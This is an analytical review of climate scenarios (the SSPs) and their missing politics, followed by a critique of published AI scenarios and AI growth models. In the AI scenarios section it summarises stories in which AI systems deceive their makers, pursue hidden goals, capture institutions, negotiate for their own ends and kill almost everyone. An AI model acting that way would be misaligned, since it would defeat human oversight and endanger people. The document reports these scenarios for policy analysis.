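Now a decline in institutions can slow growth, but a recession still can't bring down a government. Full feedback lets all three affect each other:

$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, Y_t, C_t), \quad Y_{t+1} = h(Y_t, G_t, C_t), \quad C_{t+1} = k(C_t, Y_t, G_t)$$

A drought can cut incomes, which can make a state less stable and lead it to abandon its climate policy. Leininger and colleagues want scenarios to include such chains of effects in the longer term. They give the example of protests against higher fuel prices, which can lead governments to cut emissions less. More immediately, they want the IPCC's working groups to review the evidence on politics and climate action, and researchers to compile an open inventory of political indicators.

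The fourth repair is to write new narratives, either alongside the five or in place of them.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves out | Cost to the common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Researchers get a number for politics, conflict or gender | Any study that doesn't use it | Very low |
| New quantified driver | Political decline can lower the standard GDP figures | Effects of recessions and warming on politics | Everyone has to agree on one projection, and new studies no longer match old ones |
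| Feedback in the model | War, poverty and warming can make each other worse | Causes that researchers can't yet estimate | Each pathway no longer has a single GDP series |
| New narratives | Futures outside the present five | The numbers, until somebody calculates them | More cases, and fewer studies of each |

Feedback from warming and politics to income is the hardest addition to make without losing a common standard. The SSPs are easy to share because income in SSP2, for example, is the same whatever the climate does. Once warming and politics can change income, each combination of society and climate has its own GDP series. With five SSPs and the four original levels of forcing, that makes 20 series, or 120 if six modelling teams each calculate their own. O'Neill and colleagues support some scenarios that include climate damage, but want them clearly labelled so that nobody counts the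 damage twice.

Conflict can be added with less work. Petrova and Hegre's corrected incomes already include the feedback between war and poverty while keeping a single income series for each pathway. If the SSP teams adopted figures like these as the standard GDP projections, every study that uses GDP would include the average economic cost of civil war without extra work. This seems the best approach for disruptions that are common enough to average, though it can't account for wars between major powers.

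New narratives appeal most to people who think the whole set is too conventional. *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, by Pereira, Gibson and colleagues, argues that incremental extensions are unlikely to capture the changes needed to stop the loss of biodiversity. They argue that scenarios mostly explore change within present institutions, including economies that have to grow. They want people outside the modelling community, including holders of Indigenous knowledge, to help write futures worth aiming for. Two of the SSPs' developers, Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren, are among the authors.

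The new stories would also need new modelling tools. Pereira and colleagues mapped 197 models used to study the future and found that almost half were IAMs, climate models or models of the whole economy. Only four were agent-based models, which simulate many separate people or organisations reacting to each other. A narrative about a social movement would be hard to put into most of the other models.

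But their proposal wouldn't satisfy the critics who want scenarios to include wars and failed states. It concentrates on desirable futures, although Pereira and colleagues concede that existing scenarios may be too optimistic about the consequences of carrying on as we are. If there were room for only two or three new narratives, the designers would have to choose how many to give to desirable futures and how many to worse ones.

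Pedde and colleagues doubt that more data can fix the exclusion of Southern researchers. A governance score for Ghana calculated in Austria adds a variable but no Ghanaian view of the future. They suggest letting regional groups interpret the global SSPs as a shared reference instead of using them as fixed inputs, and using "family trees" to trace how later studies derive from earlier ones. This would make local futures more varied, but also make a study from Ghana harder to compare with one from Vietnam.

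### How quickly the cases multiply

Suppose the scenario writers add three levels of conflict (low, medium and high) and two shock states (a pandemic happens or it doesn't). The number of cases is

$$5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$$

before anyone has chosen a level of warming. With four levels of forcing, it is 120.

A smaller design would keep medium conflict and no pandemic as the normal case, then change one thing at a time. Each pathway would need three variants: low conflict, high conflict and a pandemic.

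| Design | Cases | Cases with four levels of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| The five SSPs as they are | 5 | 20 |
| One change at a time, in SSP2 and SSP3 only | 11 | 44 |
| One change at a time, in every SSP | 20 | 80 |
| Every combination | 30 | 120 |

Eleven cases are manageable, but none covers a pandemic in a country with a high level of conflict, which may be the case a health ministry most needs to study.

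More cases also mean fewer studies of each. If each of the 715 studies that combined society and climate had used one case, the present grid would average about 36 studies per square, and a grid of 120 squares would average about six. Many studies used more than one case, so the real averages are higher, but the drop would still be sixfold.

Researchers already find five pathways a lot to work with. Of the 155 regional studies that Pedde and colleagues reviewed, 40 used only four SSPs, and nearly all of these left out either SSP2 or SSP4. In the 2020 evaluation, SSP2 accounted for 30% of use, and RCP8.5, the highest level of forcing, for 29%. Optional stress tests on one or two pathways would therefore be safer than a larger compulsory set. A team studying hospitals could add the pandemic test, while everyone else kept the same five pathways.

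O'Neill and colleagues also suggested using more systematic methods to move beyond the two axes. One of these, scenario discovery, involves running a computer model many times and searching the results for combinations of assumptions that produce a particular outcome. This could help researchers choose a small set of scenarios that covers the important differences. The model would still need to include conflict and shocks for the search to find them.

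### What happened to the 2020 recommendations

The 2020 evaluation made 20 recommendations. The table covers the ones that bear most closely on the critics' complaints.

| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the scenarios regularly | Population and GDP replaced in 2024 and updated again in 2025 |
| Provide online repositories | A website for extensions since 2024 |
| Add numerical indicators of vulnerability and resilience | Available as extensions, not as core drivers |
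| Provide reference scenarios with climate policies and climate damage | Current policies are in the newest climate-model scenarios, but damage is not |
| Check whether the range of futures is too wide or too narrow | The highest emissions are gone, while the range of societies is under review |
| Make the process as inclusive as possible | Recruitment from outside the Global North has begun |
| Develop a more diverse set of global SSPs | Still five |
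| Consider how scenarios can best account for shocks | Under discussion |

The teams have made the most progress where they did not have to change the five narratives. *An Update of The Shared Socio-economic Pathways (SSP)*, presented by KC, Dellink and colleagues (2024) in a February 2024 webinar, set out four levels of ambition. A team could change only the starting year, update the projections with newer models, rewrite the narratives as well, or replace the whole framework. The 2024 revision updated the projections but not the narratives. The presenters listed poverty and equity as "new elements" still to come, but IIASA describes the May 2025 version of the database as an update of GDP and population. IIASA planned to publish new IAM results in 2026.

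Beginning with the numbers made sense. O'Neill and colleagues had recommended updating them at least every five years and keeping the narratives more stable, since a pathway that keeps changing is a poor common standard. But in the same evaluation they also recommended broadening the projections of governance and conflict and integrating them into the SSPs, and six years later these projections are still extensions.

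### The Scenario Evolution Process

The larger changes now depend on the Scenario Evolution Process, which researchers launched in February 2026 to decide what should follow the SSPs. The process could lead to anything from an update to entirely new scenarios, which is why it is called an "evolution", according to the University of Denver's *FAQs* page.

On its main page for the process, the University of Denver puts five questions to researchers:

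- Which subjects should the scenarios cover?
- Should they explore what might happen, or help people work out how to reach a goal?
- Should societies be able to switch pathways in response to a crisis, and how?
- Should the narratives include shocks such as pandemics and conflicts, and how?
- Should the scenarios run beyond 2100?

The purpose of a set of scenarios affects how the other questions are answered. A scenario for exploring risks should include a collapse if one is plausible. In a scenario for planning a route to a goal, collapse would more likely be a failure to avoid. A set meant to serve both purposes would need more pathways.

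Political decline is less prominent in the organisers' diagnosis. *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) lists three main problems: scenarios that unrealistically assume no climate policy or climate damage, too little attention to equity, and narratives that are hard to apply locally. The organisers do, however, plan to consult political scientists, whom they describe as under-represented. Jonathan Moyer, one of the chairs, and Marina Andrijevic, a member of the working group, have worked on conflict and governance projections, so the subject is unlikely to be forgotten.

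Organisers are collecting views through a survey, workshops and a special issue of the journal *Futures*. The survey has separate versions for people who build or use the scenarios, people who only read the research, and newcomers. It stays open until the end of 2026, according to the University of Denver's *Survey Stocktake and June 30 Community Webinar*. At that webinar the organisers presented early findings on respondents' regions and sectors, and discussed gaps and biases in participation. They do not appear to have published written results since. Even the final results may over-represent people who already use the SSPs, because answering is voluntary and they have the most reason to take part.

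The special issue's editors want proposals for new frameworks or parts of them, "moving beyond mere critique" (IIASA, *Special Issue in Futures and July iEMSs Workshop*). Drafts are due by 3 January 2027. Workshops continue until mid-2027, and van Ruijven and colleagues expect an expert meeting that year to propose next steps, possibly including new narratives and drivers. The University of Denver's *Survey* page had listed a high-level workshop for late 2026, so the meeting may have been delayed, or these may be two different meetings.

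A lack of money could delay it further. The university is asking for funds for travel, workshops, part-time coordinators and technical staff. If the money doesn't come, updating the existing numbers will be much easier than writing new narratives with people who have not taken part before.

The university dates the process from 2026 to 2030 on its main page, but its FAQs extend the timeline into 2035. The later date looks more realistic for anything ambitious. The original SSPs took about five years from the Boulder workshop to the overview of the numbers. At the same pace, an expert meeting in 2027 would lead to a complete new set in about 2032, probably too late for the IPCC's seventh assessment.

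## Whose politics do AI scenarios contain?

Researchers who study the effects of AI have no standard set of scenarios like the SSPs. They have no common figures for income or unemployment in 2040, so two teams can assume quite different futures without anyone noticing. The best evidence of what a standard set would leave out is therefore what the scenarios published so far leave out.

Rivalry between the United States and China drives several of the best-known AI scenarios, so the usual complaint that the SSPs leave out conflict doesn't apply to them unchanged. But most of the politics in these scenarios involves two governments and a few companies, and other countries play little part.

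### The published scenarios

The most detailed of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a single story with two endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its research until they surpass humans at everything. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind, partly because Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's systems. In October 2027 a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers, and a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and the United States ends up dominating a peaceful world. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked forwards, repeatedly asking what would happen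 next, whereas the SSP designers started from outcomes and worked backwards.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote eight scenarios for RAND, an American research organisation, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A summary on Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of the scenarios. In "Cold War 2" many actors develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s" development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead of everyone else. In "The Corked Bottle" a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

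Two official sets of scenarios are closer in form to the SSPs. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores each future on nine kinds of ability, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation.

The British government has the other set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to the best systems, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. The five scenarios are:

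- "Slow Burn": progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected.
- "Open Frontier": progress slows, but cheap systems that anyone can download spread widely, including to criminals.
- "Augmented Growth": AI does much of the work of office staff, most of whom keep their jobs, and allies agree on safety standards.
- "Transformation Economy": AI of similar ability replaces many of those staff, and the profits go mostly to American companies.
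- "Take-Off": AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and secretly pursues its own goals during an arms race.

The government's chief scientific adviser wants departments to use these scenarios as a "shared baseline", the same purpose the SSPs were meant to serve beyond a single government.

The table puts the same questions to both endings of *AI 2027* and to the two official sets.

| Question | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | British set | OECD set |
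|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the authors work? | United States | United States | British government | OECD, Paris |
| Whom did they consult? | Experts, in interviews | Experts, in interviews | 13 departments and public bodies, 16 outside experts | Nine national delegations, an OECD expert group, nine outside experts |
| Which states act? | United States, China | United States, China | United States, China, and allies in one scenario | None |
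| Which only appear? | Britain, Russia, India, Israel, European countries | The same, plus Africa, South America and the Middle East | Britain, other middle powers, China's customers | None |
| Is there war? | Cyberattacks and an arms build-up | Cyberattacks and threats of war | Conflict in East Asia in one scenario | Not part of the definitions |
| Is there a pandemic? | AI releases biological weapons | No | No | Not part of the definitions |
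| Do institutions break down? | AI captures them | AI helps to overthrow China's government | No | Not part of the definitions |
| Do domestic politics change events? | The public protests without effect | Public pressure helps to swing the vote | Opposition slows adoption in some sectors | Not part of the definitions |

### A small circle of authors

In their biographies, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the lead author as a former OpenAI employee and the others as a champion forecaster, a former AI safety researcher who founded a policy group, a Harvard student and a blogger. The blogger's post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, also lists a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. The biographies mention AI research, forecasting and American policy, but no expertise on China, whose leaders make many of the decisions in the story.

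None of the 16 outside experts for the British set lists an affiliation in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Most work at British universities and think tanks, and one works for Google DeepMind, whose products the scenarios are about. The previous British set, which the same office wrote in 2023 and published in 2025, drew on more than 70 experts. That project also commissioned an exercise to gauge public views of the scenarios, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The newer set lists workshops for civil servants and expert reviews, but no similar exercise with the public.

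The OECD consulted more widely than the SSP designers did at the start. Hobbs and colleagues thank a computer scientist in Chile and delegations from Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, among others, but list no African delegation. They also left politics, including their own, out of the scenario definitions, so an Indian delegate had little chance to change how the OECD sees India's role. The wider consultation probably mattered more for technical points. For instance, Hobbs and colleagues note that AI reasons much less well in languages with little written material to train on. An AI that matches human professionals in English may therefore be a mediocre assistant in much of Africa.

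The sets also borrow from one another. "Take-Off" follows *AI 2027* closely. Both have a leaked memo about a deceptive AI, an American partnership of companies and government, companies that pay people to record themselves doing tasks, and limited access for Washington's closest intelligence allies. Both use the phrase "blind and defenceless" (in American spelling in the original) for a country that falls slightly behind. The British team very probably used *AI 2027*, although its reference list omits it. The list does include the OECD paper, and a sentence about robots appears almost word for word in the British and OECD sets. A Hamish Hobbs, by then at a British think tank, is among the reviewers of the British set.

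Another shared source is the International AI Safety Report, a research assessment commissioned by governments. Its writers contributed to the OECD paper, which then fed into the report's 2026 edition, according to a page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The British set also cites the report, as does the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a European think tank's set of five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. All three teams also relied on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Where the three sets describe similar futures, the reason may simply be that their teams read the same few sources.

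Climate scenario writing became concentrated in a few places because only they had the models, money and experienced teams. AI scenarios have no equivalent of an integrated assessment model, so a small group can write them with little equipment. But the people with the best information about AI mostly work for a handful of companies or move in the same circles, so a common set of AI scenarios would probably also come from a narrow group unless its organisers worked to prevent that from the start.

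### Scenarios written in and for Africa

A project in Senegal showed that a wider group of people can help write AI scenarios. *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* describes how the School of International Futures, a British foresight organisation, worked with four researchers from an African network and held workshops online and in Dakar. The organisation published the four resulting scenarios in *The future of AI in Africa*. They deal with how AI might develop within the continent, with an emphasis on inclusion and responsibility.

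The subject is useful, but it repeats the SSPs' division of labour, in which people in Africa describe Africa and people in the United States and Europe describe the world. An African scenario that assumes the global race can't be used to explore whether the race has to happen.

Researchers in South Africa do write global scenarios. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies, lists four: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War. The programme is now revising them, in part because critics say that futures work underestimates how fast AI is changing. The scenarios are not specifically about AI, but they come close to providing the missing comparison between the SSPs and global futures written outside the North. One of the four includes a world war, which no SSP does. This may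 be because the institute studies security, rather than because it is in South Africa.

The programme's view of AI is less distinctive. To prevent a crisis, it wants the United States and China to cooperate and governments to regulate companies such as OpenAI effectively. So the programme, though based in Pretoria, also treats two states and a few companies as decisive. Adding African authors would not automatically remove the focus on the two powers, which is partly accurate.

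### Two powers and their audience

In *AI 2027*, Britain has an agreement to test OpenBrain's systems before release but learns nothing from it, because OpenBrain doesn't count internal use as release. When a memo leaks, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but the summits change nothing. Russia later hints at "strategic countermeasures" that never happen. *AI 2027* covers Africa, South America and the Middle East, home to more than two billion people, in one sentence, where they "watch uneasily" as they become irrelevant. Another sentence covers the end of poverty in developing countries, through foreign aid and a basic income.

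Kokotajlo and colleagues can defend this as a forecast. The Government Office for Science agrees that only American and Chinese laboratories have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to build AGI in the next five years, so a story about who builds it first will naturally follow those two countries.

But the defence doesn't cover countries that control something the builders need. In the scenario, a Taiwanese company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China considers blockading or invading the island, and China and America both move forces around it, but nobody in Taiwan makes any decisions. A Taiwanese government that rationed chips, or demanded a security guarantee in return for them, could slow the race or change who wins it. The British evidence also mentions Gulf states with cheap energy and capital, and the minerals that the industry depends on, but no country bargains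 with these in the British narratives either.

Most of the world appears in those narratives as a market. In "Open Frontier", Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe, and China turns that dependence into influence. The narratives name no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, warns of economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly or inadequately. The warning makes slow adoption sound like a choice, when a country may lack the electricity and money to adopt AI faster.

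Britain is weak in the British team's scenarios partly because the team assumed that the British government does nothing new. It did this to leave departments free to test any policy. Other governments can still act. In "Take-Off", the United States takes joint control of its leading companies, China nationalises its AI sector, and Britain loses influence. The SSPs leave out climate policy for a similar reason, but the British exclusion is wider because it covers anything new the government might do. A reader who forgets this assumption could conclude from Britain's weakness that middle powers are helpless.

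Each set is also written for a particular audience. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another RAND project, the "Day After AGI" exercises. In each exercise, participants face a crisis for American security or the American economy, and somebody plays the president's national security adviser. Kenya has no part in these exercises because they are about what the US government should do. The SSPs had an international audience from the beginning, and a common set of AI scenarios written for a similar audience would face more pressure to give other countries a role. The focus on two powers seems likely to recur in a common set, though less strongly than in scenarios written for one government.

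### Voters, workers and courts

The SSPs lost much of their politics when researchers turned their narratives into numbers. AI scenarios are still mostly narratives, and *AI 2027* gives many of its characters motives. Rival companies lobby for regulation when they fall behind, a president listens to advisers from the technology industry, and committee members privately imagine taking over the world.

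The public matters too. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down partly because of "immense public pressure", and that vote decides between extinction and utopia. But the public has no vote of its own, and the same protests and headlines fail to persuade the committee in the race ending.

Legislatures and courts have even less influence. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Congress later issues subpoenas and pays some displaced workers. The president closes the projects of five rival companies and has their computers sold to OpenBrain, which is legally possible only because the companies' leaders agree not to sue. Courts come closest to having influence during the 2028 election, when the committee considers using its AI to help one side but gives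 both parties equal access, partly because it fears how Congress, the public and the courts would react.

These are defensible guesses, since the main events take months and lawsuits take years. The treatment of workers is harder to defend. People lose their jobs in both endings, and in both the AI manages the change so skilfully that they are "happy to be replaced". The wording is nearly identical, although the AI is treacherous in one ending and loyal in the other. The scenario therefore leaves out what might be the largest political conflict of the period, over who gets the income that AI produces. No trade union strikes, and no government falls because it handled the job losses badly.

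The British scenarios have fewer characters but more opposition to AI. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against AI, and public hostility discourages its use in hospitals, schools and the courts. In "Transformation Economy", AI is the decisive political issue and there are large protests. The protests change nothing in the scenario because any response would be a British government policy, which the team excluded. Workers mostly accept lower wages and less secure jobs, although the evidence used for the scenarios includes the possibility that workers may resist automation.

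AI scenarios have already begun to lose their politics in the same way the SSPs did, as their narratives are reduced to numbers. On the British scale, the "Open Frontier" scenario scores 2 for global cooperation. Readers cannot tell from that score that the scenario includes a conflict in East Asia, a world split between American and Chinese systems, and frequent cyberattacks on essential services.

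The first published adaptation of the set went further. The British health department wanted futures with advanced AI, so it dropped two of the five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". "Open Frontier" is the only one in which a conflict disrupts AI development. The department also reinterpreted global cooperation as whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much say it has over international standards. "Take-Off", which the department kept, includes an arms race, but a health service also has good reason to study the scenario in which hostile states keep disrupting infrastructure.

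If researchers quantify a future set of AI scenarios for economic models, they will most likely use capability scores and measures of adoption, which already exist. The OECD scenarios already take this form. Domestic politics would then probably be left out again, for the same reason as in the SSPs.

### Shocks that AI causes, and those it doesn't

AI scenarios contain many sudden events. In one, China steals an AI system in February 2027. In two British scenarios, a fall in the value of AI companies in 2028 hits the wider economy. The plot of "The Corked Bottle" depends on a single malfunction. The British team also writes that the real future could move from one scenario into another, whereas none of the SSPs changes into another.

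The reasons for using smooth trends in the SSPs mostly don't apply to AI scenarios. In a story that ends in 2030, shocks don't have eighty years to average out, and a narrative doesn't need a growth equation. The OECD set is a partial exception, because Hobbs and colleagues supplemented their scenarios with extrapolations of past trends. Its four scenarios differ in the speed of progress. "Progress Stalls" would fit a world in which present methods reach their limits or one in which a blockade of Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, and these are very different futures for a finance ministry.

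Nearly all the shocks in these scenarios, including the deaths in the race ending, come from AI or from the contest over it. *AI 2027* puts other crises in a footnote, which explains that AI is second on the president's list of priorities because some crisis is always first. Its examples are an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East and domestic upheaval. These crises never divert money or attention from the race. The British team notes that the world has become less peaceful almost every year since 2014, but no civil war, coup or natural pandemic occurs in its five narratives.

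The team leaves such events to users, as the SSP designers did, and suggests testing policies against three types of shock. Its examples, which all concern AI, are safety checks that fail, large technology companies that fall behind, and universal support for safety standards. A user who follows these examples would have no prompt to consider an ordinary disaster, just as users of the SSPs before 2020 had no prompt to consider a pandemic.

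Official authorship may also soften the shocks that remain. *AI 2027* has a chapter called "China Steals Agent-2". "Take-Off" otherwise follows that story closely, but it mentions only "persistent concerns" about access to technology "through illicit means" and doesn't name a thief. Taiwan becomes one of several "strategically sensitive areas". Climate scenario writers complained that governments prefer futures they find acceptable, and these changes look like a small example of that. "Take-Off" isn't consistently cautious, though, since it openly mentions conflict in East Asia and China's growing leverage. International scenarios that needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments would probably be vaguer.

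A common set of AI scenarios would therefore probably include some shocks but omit those that begin outside the participating countries or would embarrass a participating government.

### Futures that are missing

The 2023 British method makes it possible to see how some futures disappear. The team began with five uncertainties and took the two extremes of each, which gives

$$2^5 = 32$$

combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to get a short list, but a future that the experts consider implausible has no chance, and their views depend on who they are.

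The update added a sixth uncertainty and kept the number of scenarios at five. Only "Take-Off" has the highest score for capability, and it has the lowest scores for security and global cooperation. The text doesn't claim that very capable AI rules out international cooperation, but a reader might infer it from these scores. *AI 2027* has a treaty in both endings, although two AIs negotiate it for their own purposes. Neither set of scenarios includes a treaty that people negotiate and enforce before AI surpasses them.

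Other gaps follow from the small number of actors. The countries that demand a pause in *AI 2027* never combine their markets, minerals or chip factories to enforce one. No scenario in either set has a group of poorer countries building its own systems and refusing to depend on either power. "Open Frontier" comes closest, with many countries competing at the frontier, but its providers are American, European and Chinese. The United States and China never go to war in either set, despite all the preparation for it.

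### Criticism and replies

Critics have examined the politics of AI scenarios much less closely than the politics of the SSPs. The nearest thing to an African critique, *Flows Before Borders* (2026), comes from the SSRC, an American social science organisation, and addresses the general picture of two rival camps rather than any scenario set. It argues that from an African point of view the rivalry "does not map cleanly onto territory or ideology". South Africa is a democracy, but its AI surveillance uses facial recognition from Huawei and cameras from Hikvision, both Chinese companies. Ethiopia's leading private AI ventures were collaborations with diaspora researchers in the United States and Europe.

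These examples are a problem for "Open Frontier", in which the world is largely split into an American and a Chinese sphere. A country may buy cameras from one side, hire researchers trained by the other and play the two against each other to get a better price. Spheres of influence could form later if either power made access to its systems conditional on loyalty. But a scenario should then include the governments that have to choose, some of which would refuse or bargain.

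The Government Office for Science concedes that its framing is "deliberately techno-political" and that users may need to explore the effects on society further. It also suggests that users discuss how someone elsewhere in the world would read the scenarios and whether that person would prefer a different future. This is a good question, but British civil servants will be answering it rather than people from those parts of the world.

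Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the story on other grounds in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vague statements are more likely to come true, but a specific story lets people work through the consequences, even if any particular event in it is unlikely. The team has also invited people who disagree to publish their own scenarios.

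Lifland was answering a question about probability, not about Africa or Taiwan, but the same reasoning partly defends the small cast, because a story that followed forty governments month by month would be very hard to read. That defence is weaker for Taiwan, which is essential to the plot from beginning to end.

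## Do forecasts of AI-driven growth assume that poorer countries will share in it?

The narrative AI scenarios give most countries little role, and growth models of AI only partly make up for this. The growth model that most resembles a climate model treats the world as a single economy. Models that separate countries mostly project that AI will widen the income gap between them, though by less than the accompanying warnings suggest. These forecasts largely lack the fast income convergence found in the SSPs, but it could reappear once someone extends them beyond ten years.

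### One economy for the whole world

Epoch AI describes its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in *GATE* (2025), as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. It links the economy to the development of AI in a loop:

1. The economy invests in computing hardware and in research that improves hardware and software. Together these produce "effective compute", the amount of useful computing available.
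2. Part of that computing trains AI systems, and the rest runs them. More training lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. More running capacity supplies more "digital workers" for those tasks.
3. Digital workers add to what human workers produce, so output rises.
4. Part of the extra output goes back into computing and research, and the loop starts again.

The equation for world output resembles the one behind the SSP income projections:

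$$Y = A\,T^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}, \qquad T = \left(\int_0^{f}(L_i+N_i)^{\rho}\,di + \int_f^1 L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

K and A stand for capital and productivity as before, though GATE holds A constant, and F is a fixed input such as land. T combines every task in the economy. For each task *i*, L is the number of human workers and N the number of digital ones, and *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do. Because ρ is negative, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. With ρ at −1 and AI able to do unlimited amounts of half the tasks, T rises only fourfold if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and twofold if none do. GATE models only these two extremes.

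In GATE, a planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the welfare of one representative household over time. Only average consumption counts, so welfare in the model is the same whether all the extra income goes to California or everyone gets a share. Modellers had to add special weights to some climate models to prevent transfers of money from rich regions to poor ones. GATE has no regions, so it can't represent such transfers.

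Epoch AI's model also leaves out institutions and conflict. It tracks seven quantities over time: labour, capital, computing hardware, the largest training run, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, and effective compute. Users can represent politics only by changing settings, such as capping training runs or taxing hardware, and the model doesn't include any resistance to these policies. They could imitate a blockade of Taiwan only by making computing hardware more expensive for the whole world. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model omits strategic behaviour by AI companies, and hopes that later versions will include rules reserving some jobs, such as judging, for humans.

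This is acceptable in a model meant to explore how fast automation could raise world output, but it becomes a problem when somebody needs a figure for Kenya. The easiest method is to apply GATE's growth rate to every country, which relies on the unstated assumption that the gains spread evenly.

### Models with countries in them

An IMF working paper comes closer to what a shared scenario set would need. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, divide the world into eight groups of countries. They start from a benchmark productivity gain, based on simulations for the United Kingdom, and rescale it for each group:

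$$\Delta A_i = \frac{P_i\,E_i}{P_b\,E_b}\times \text{access}_i \times \Delta A_b$$

Here *b* is the benchmark country. E is exposure, the share of workers in jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. P is preparedness, an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can get the technology freely. The resulting productivity gains go into a model of world trade and investment, which gives these increases in output after ten years, compared with a world without AI.

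| Group | Preparedness | Output gain, high case | Output gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
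| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | same as low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

If export controls halve the productivity gain in emerging and low-income countries other than China, the US gain is more than three times the gain in low-income countries. If these countries instead become as well prepared as the best-prepared in their group, the gap narrows but doesn't close.

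In these results, low-income countries share in some of the gains. The formula raises productivity in each sector of a low-income country by only about a fifth to two-fifths as much as in the same American sector, yet the country's output rises by half as much as output in the United States. Trade and investment presumably carry some of the benefit across borders.

The widening is also small. If Americans start out ten times as rich as people in the low-income group, gains of 5.4% and 2.7% make them about 10.3 times as rich. That is equivalent to a difference in growth of roughly a quarter of a point a year. The IMF estimates cover only the extra effect of AI, so the rest of the growth has to come from another projection. In IIASA's version of SSP2, poor countries outgrow rich ones by 1.4 points a year. If the IMF estimates were added to that projection, incomes would still converge, only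 slightly more slowly.

The poorest countries are barely distinguished from others. The low-income group consists of Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal. The twelve African countries whose projected growth Buhaug and Vestby found implausible are all in "Rest of the world". The United Arab Emirates is also in that group, so it is given the preparedness of a low-income country even though a larger share of its people use AI than in any other country.

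The model includes politics only as part of the preparedness score, which stays fixed in each simulation. Myanmar, where civil war has spread since the 2021 coup, scores 0.33, the same as peaceful Laos. In the model, nobody in either country can block automation, and AI can't destabilise a government. The model also leaves out foreign ownership, so it can't show profits going abroad to the owners of a country's most automated companies.

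An IMF scenario exercise takes more account of politics. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describe two futures in which AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. In one, regulation, public hostility and poor infrastructure slow its spread. In the other, it spreads quickly with little resistance. Participants expected rich countries to gain most in both, but thought these countries might also face more political resistance because more of their workers are exposed to AI. Politics could therefore slow rich countries' gains and narrow the gap with poorer ones. The estimates by Cerutti and colleagues can't capture this effect, and Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that those estimates don't explicitly include institutional and organisational frictions. The exercise had a narrow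 set of participants. Of the ten institutions listed, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters outside North America, although the IMF's staff come from many countries.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, compares 16 industries in 56 economies and also concludes that generative AI will probably widen income gaps in the near term. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) says that poorer countries may gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. These findings are not fully independent of earlier ones, because Gambacorta and colleagues also explain the differences by exposure and preparedness. An error in how economists measure those would therefore affect several studies.

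### What a ten-year delay would do

Over longer periods, the timing of adoption matters as well as the size of the gain. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) models Asian economies and finds that well-prepared rich countries adopt AI early and grow faster at once. Poorer countries adopt it later, and at first they grow more slowly because borrowing becomes more expensive. The paper describes the resulting divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting.

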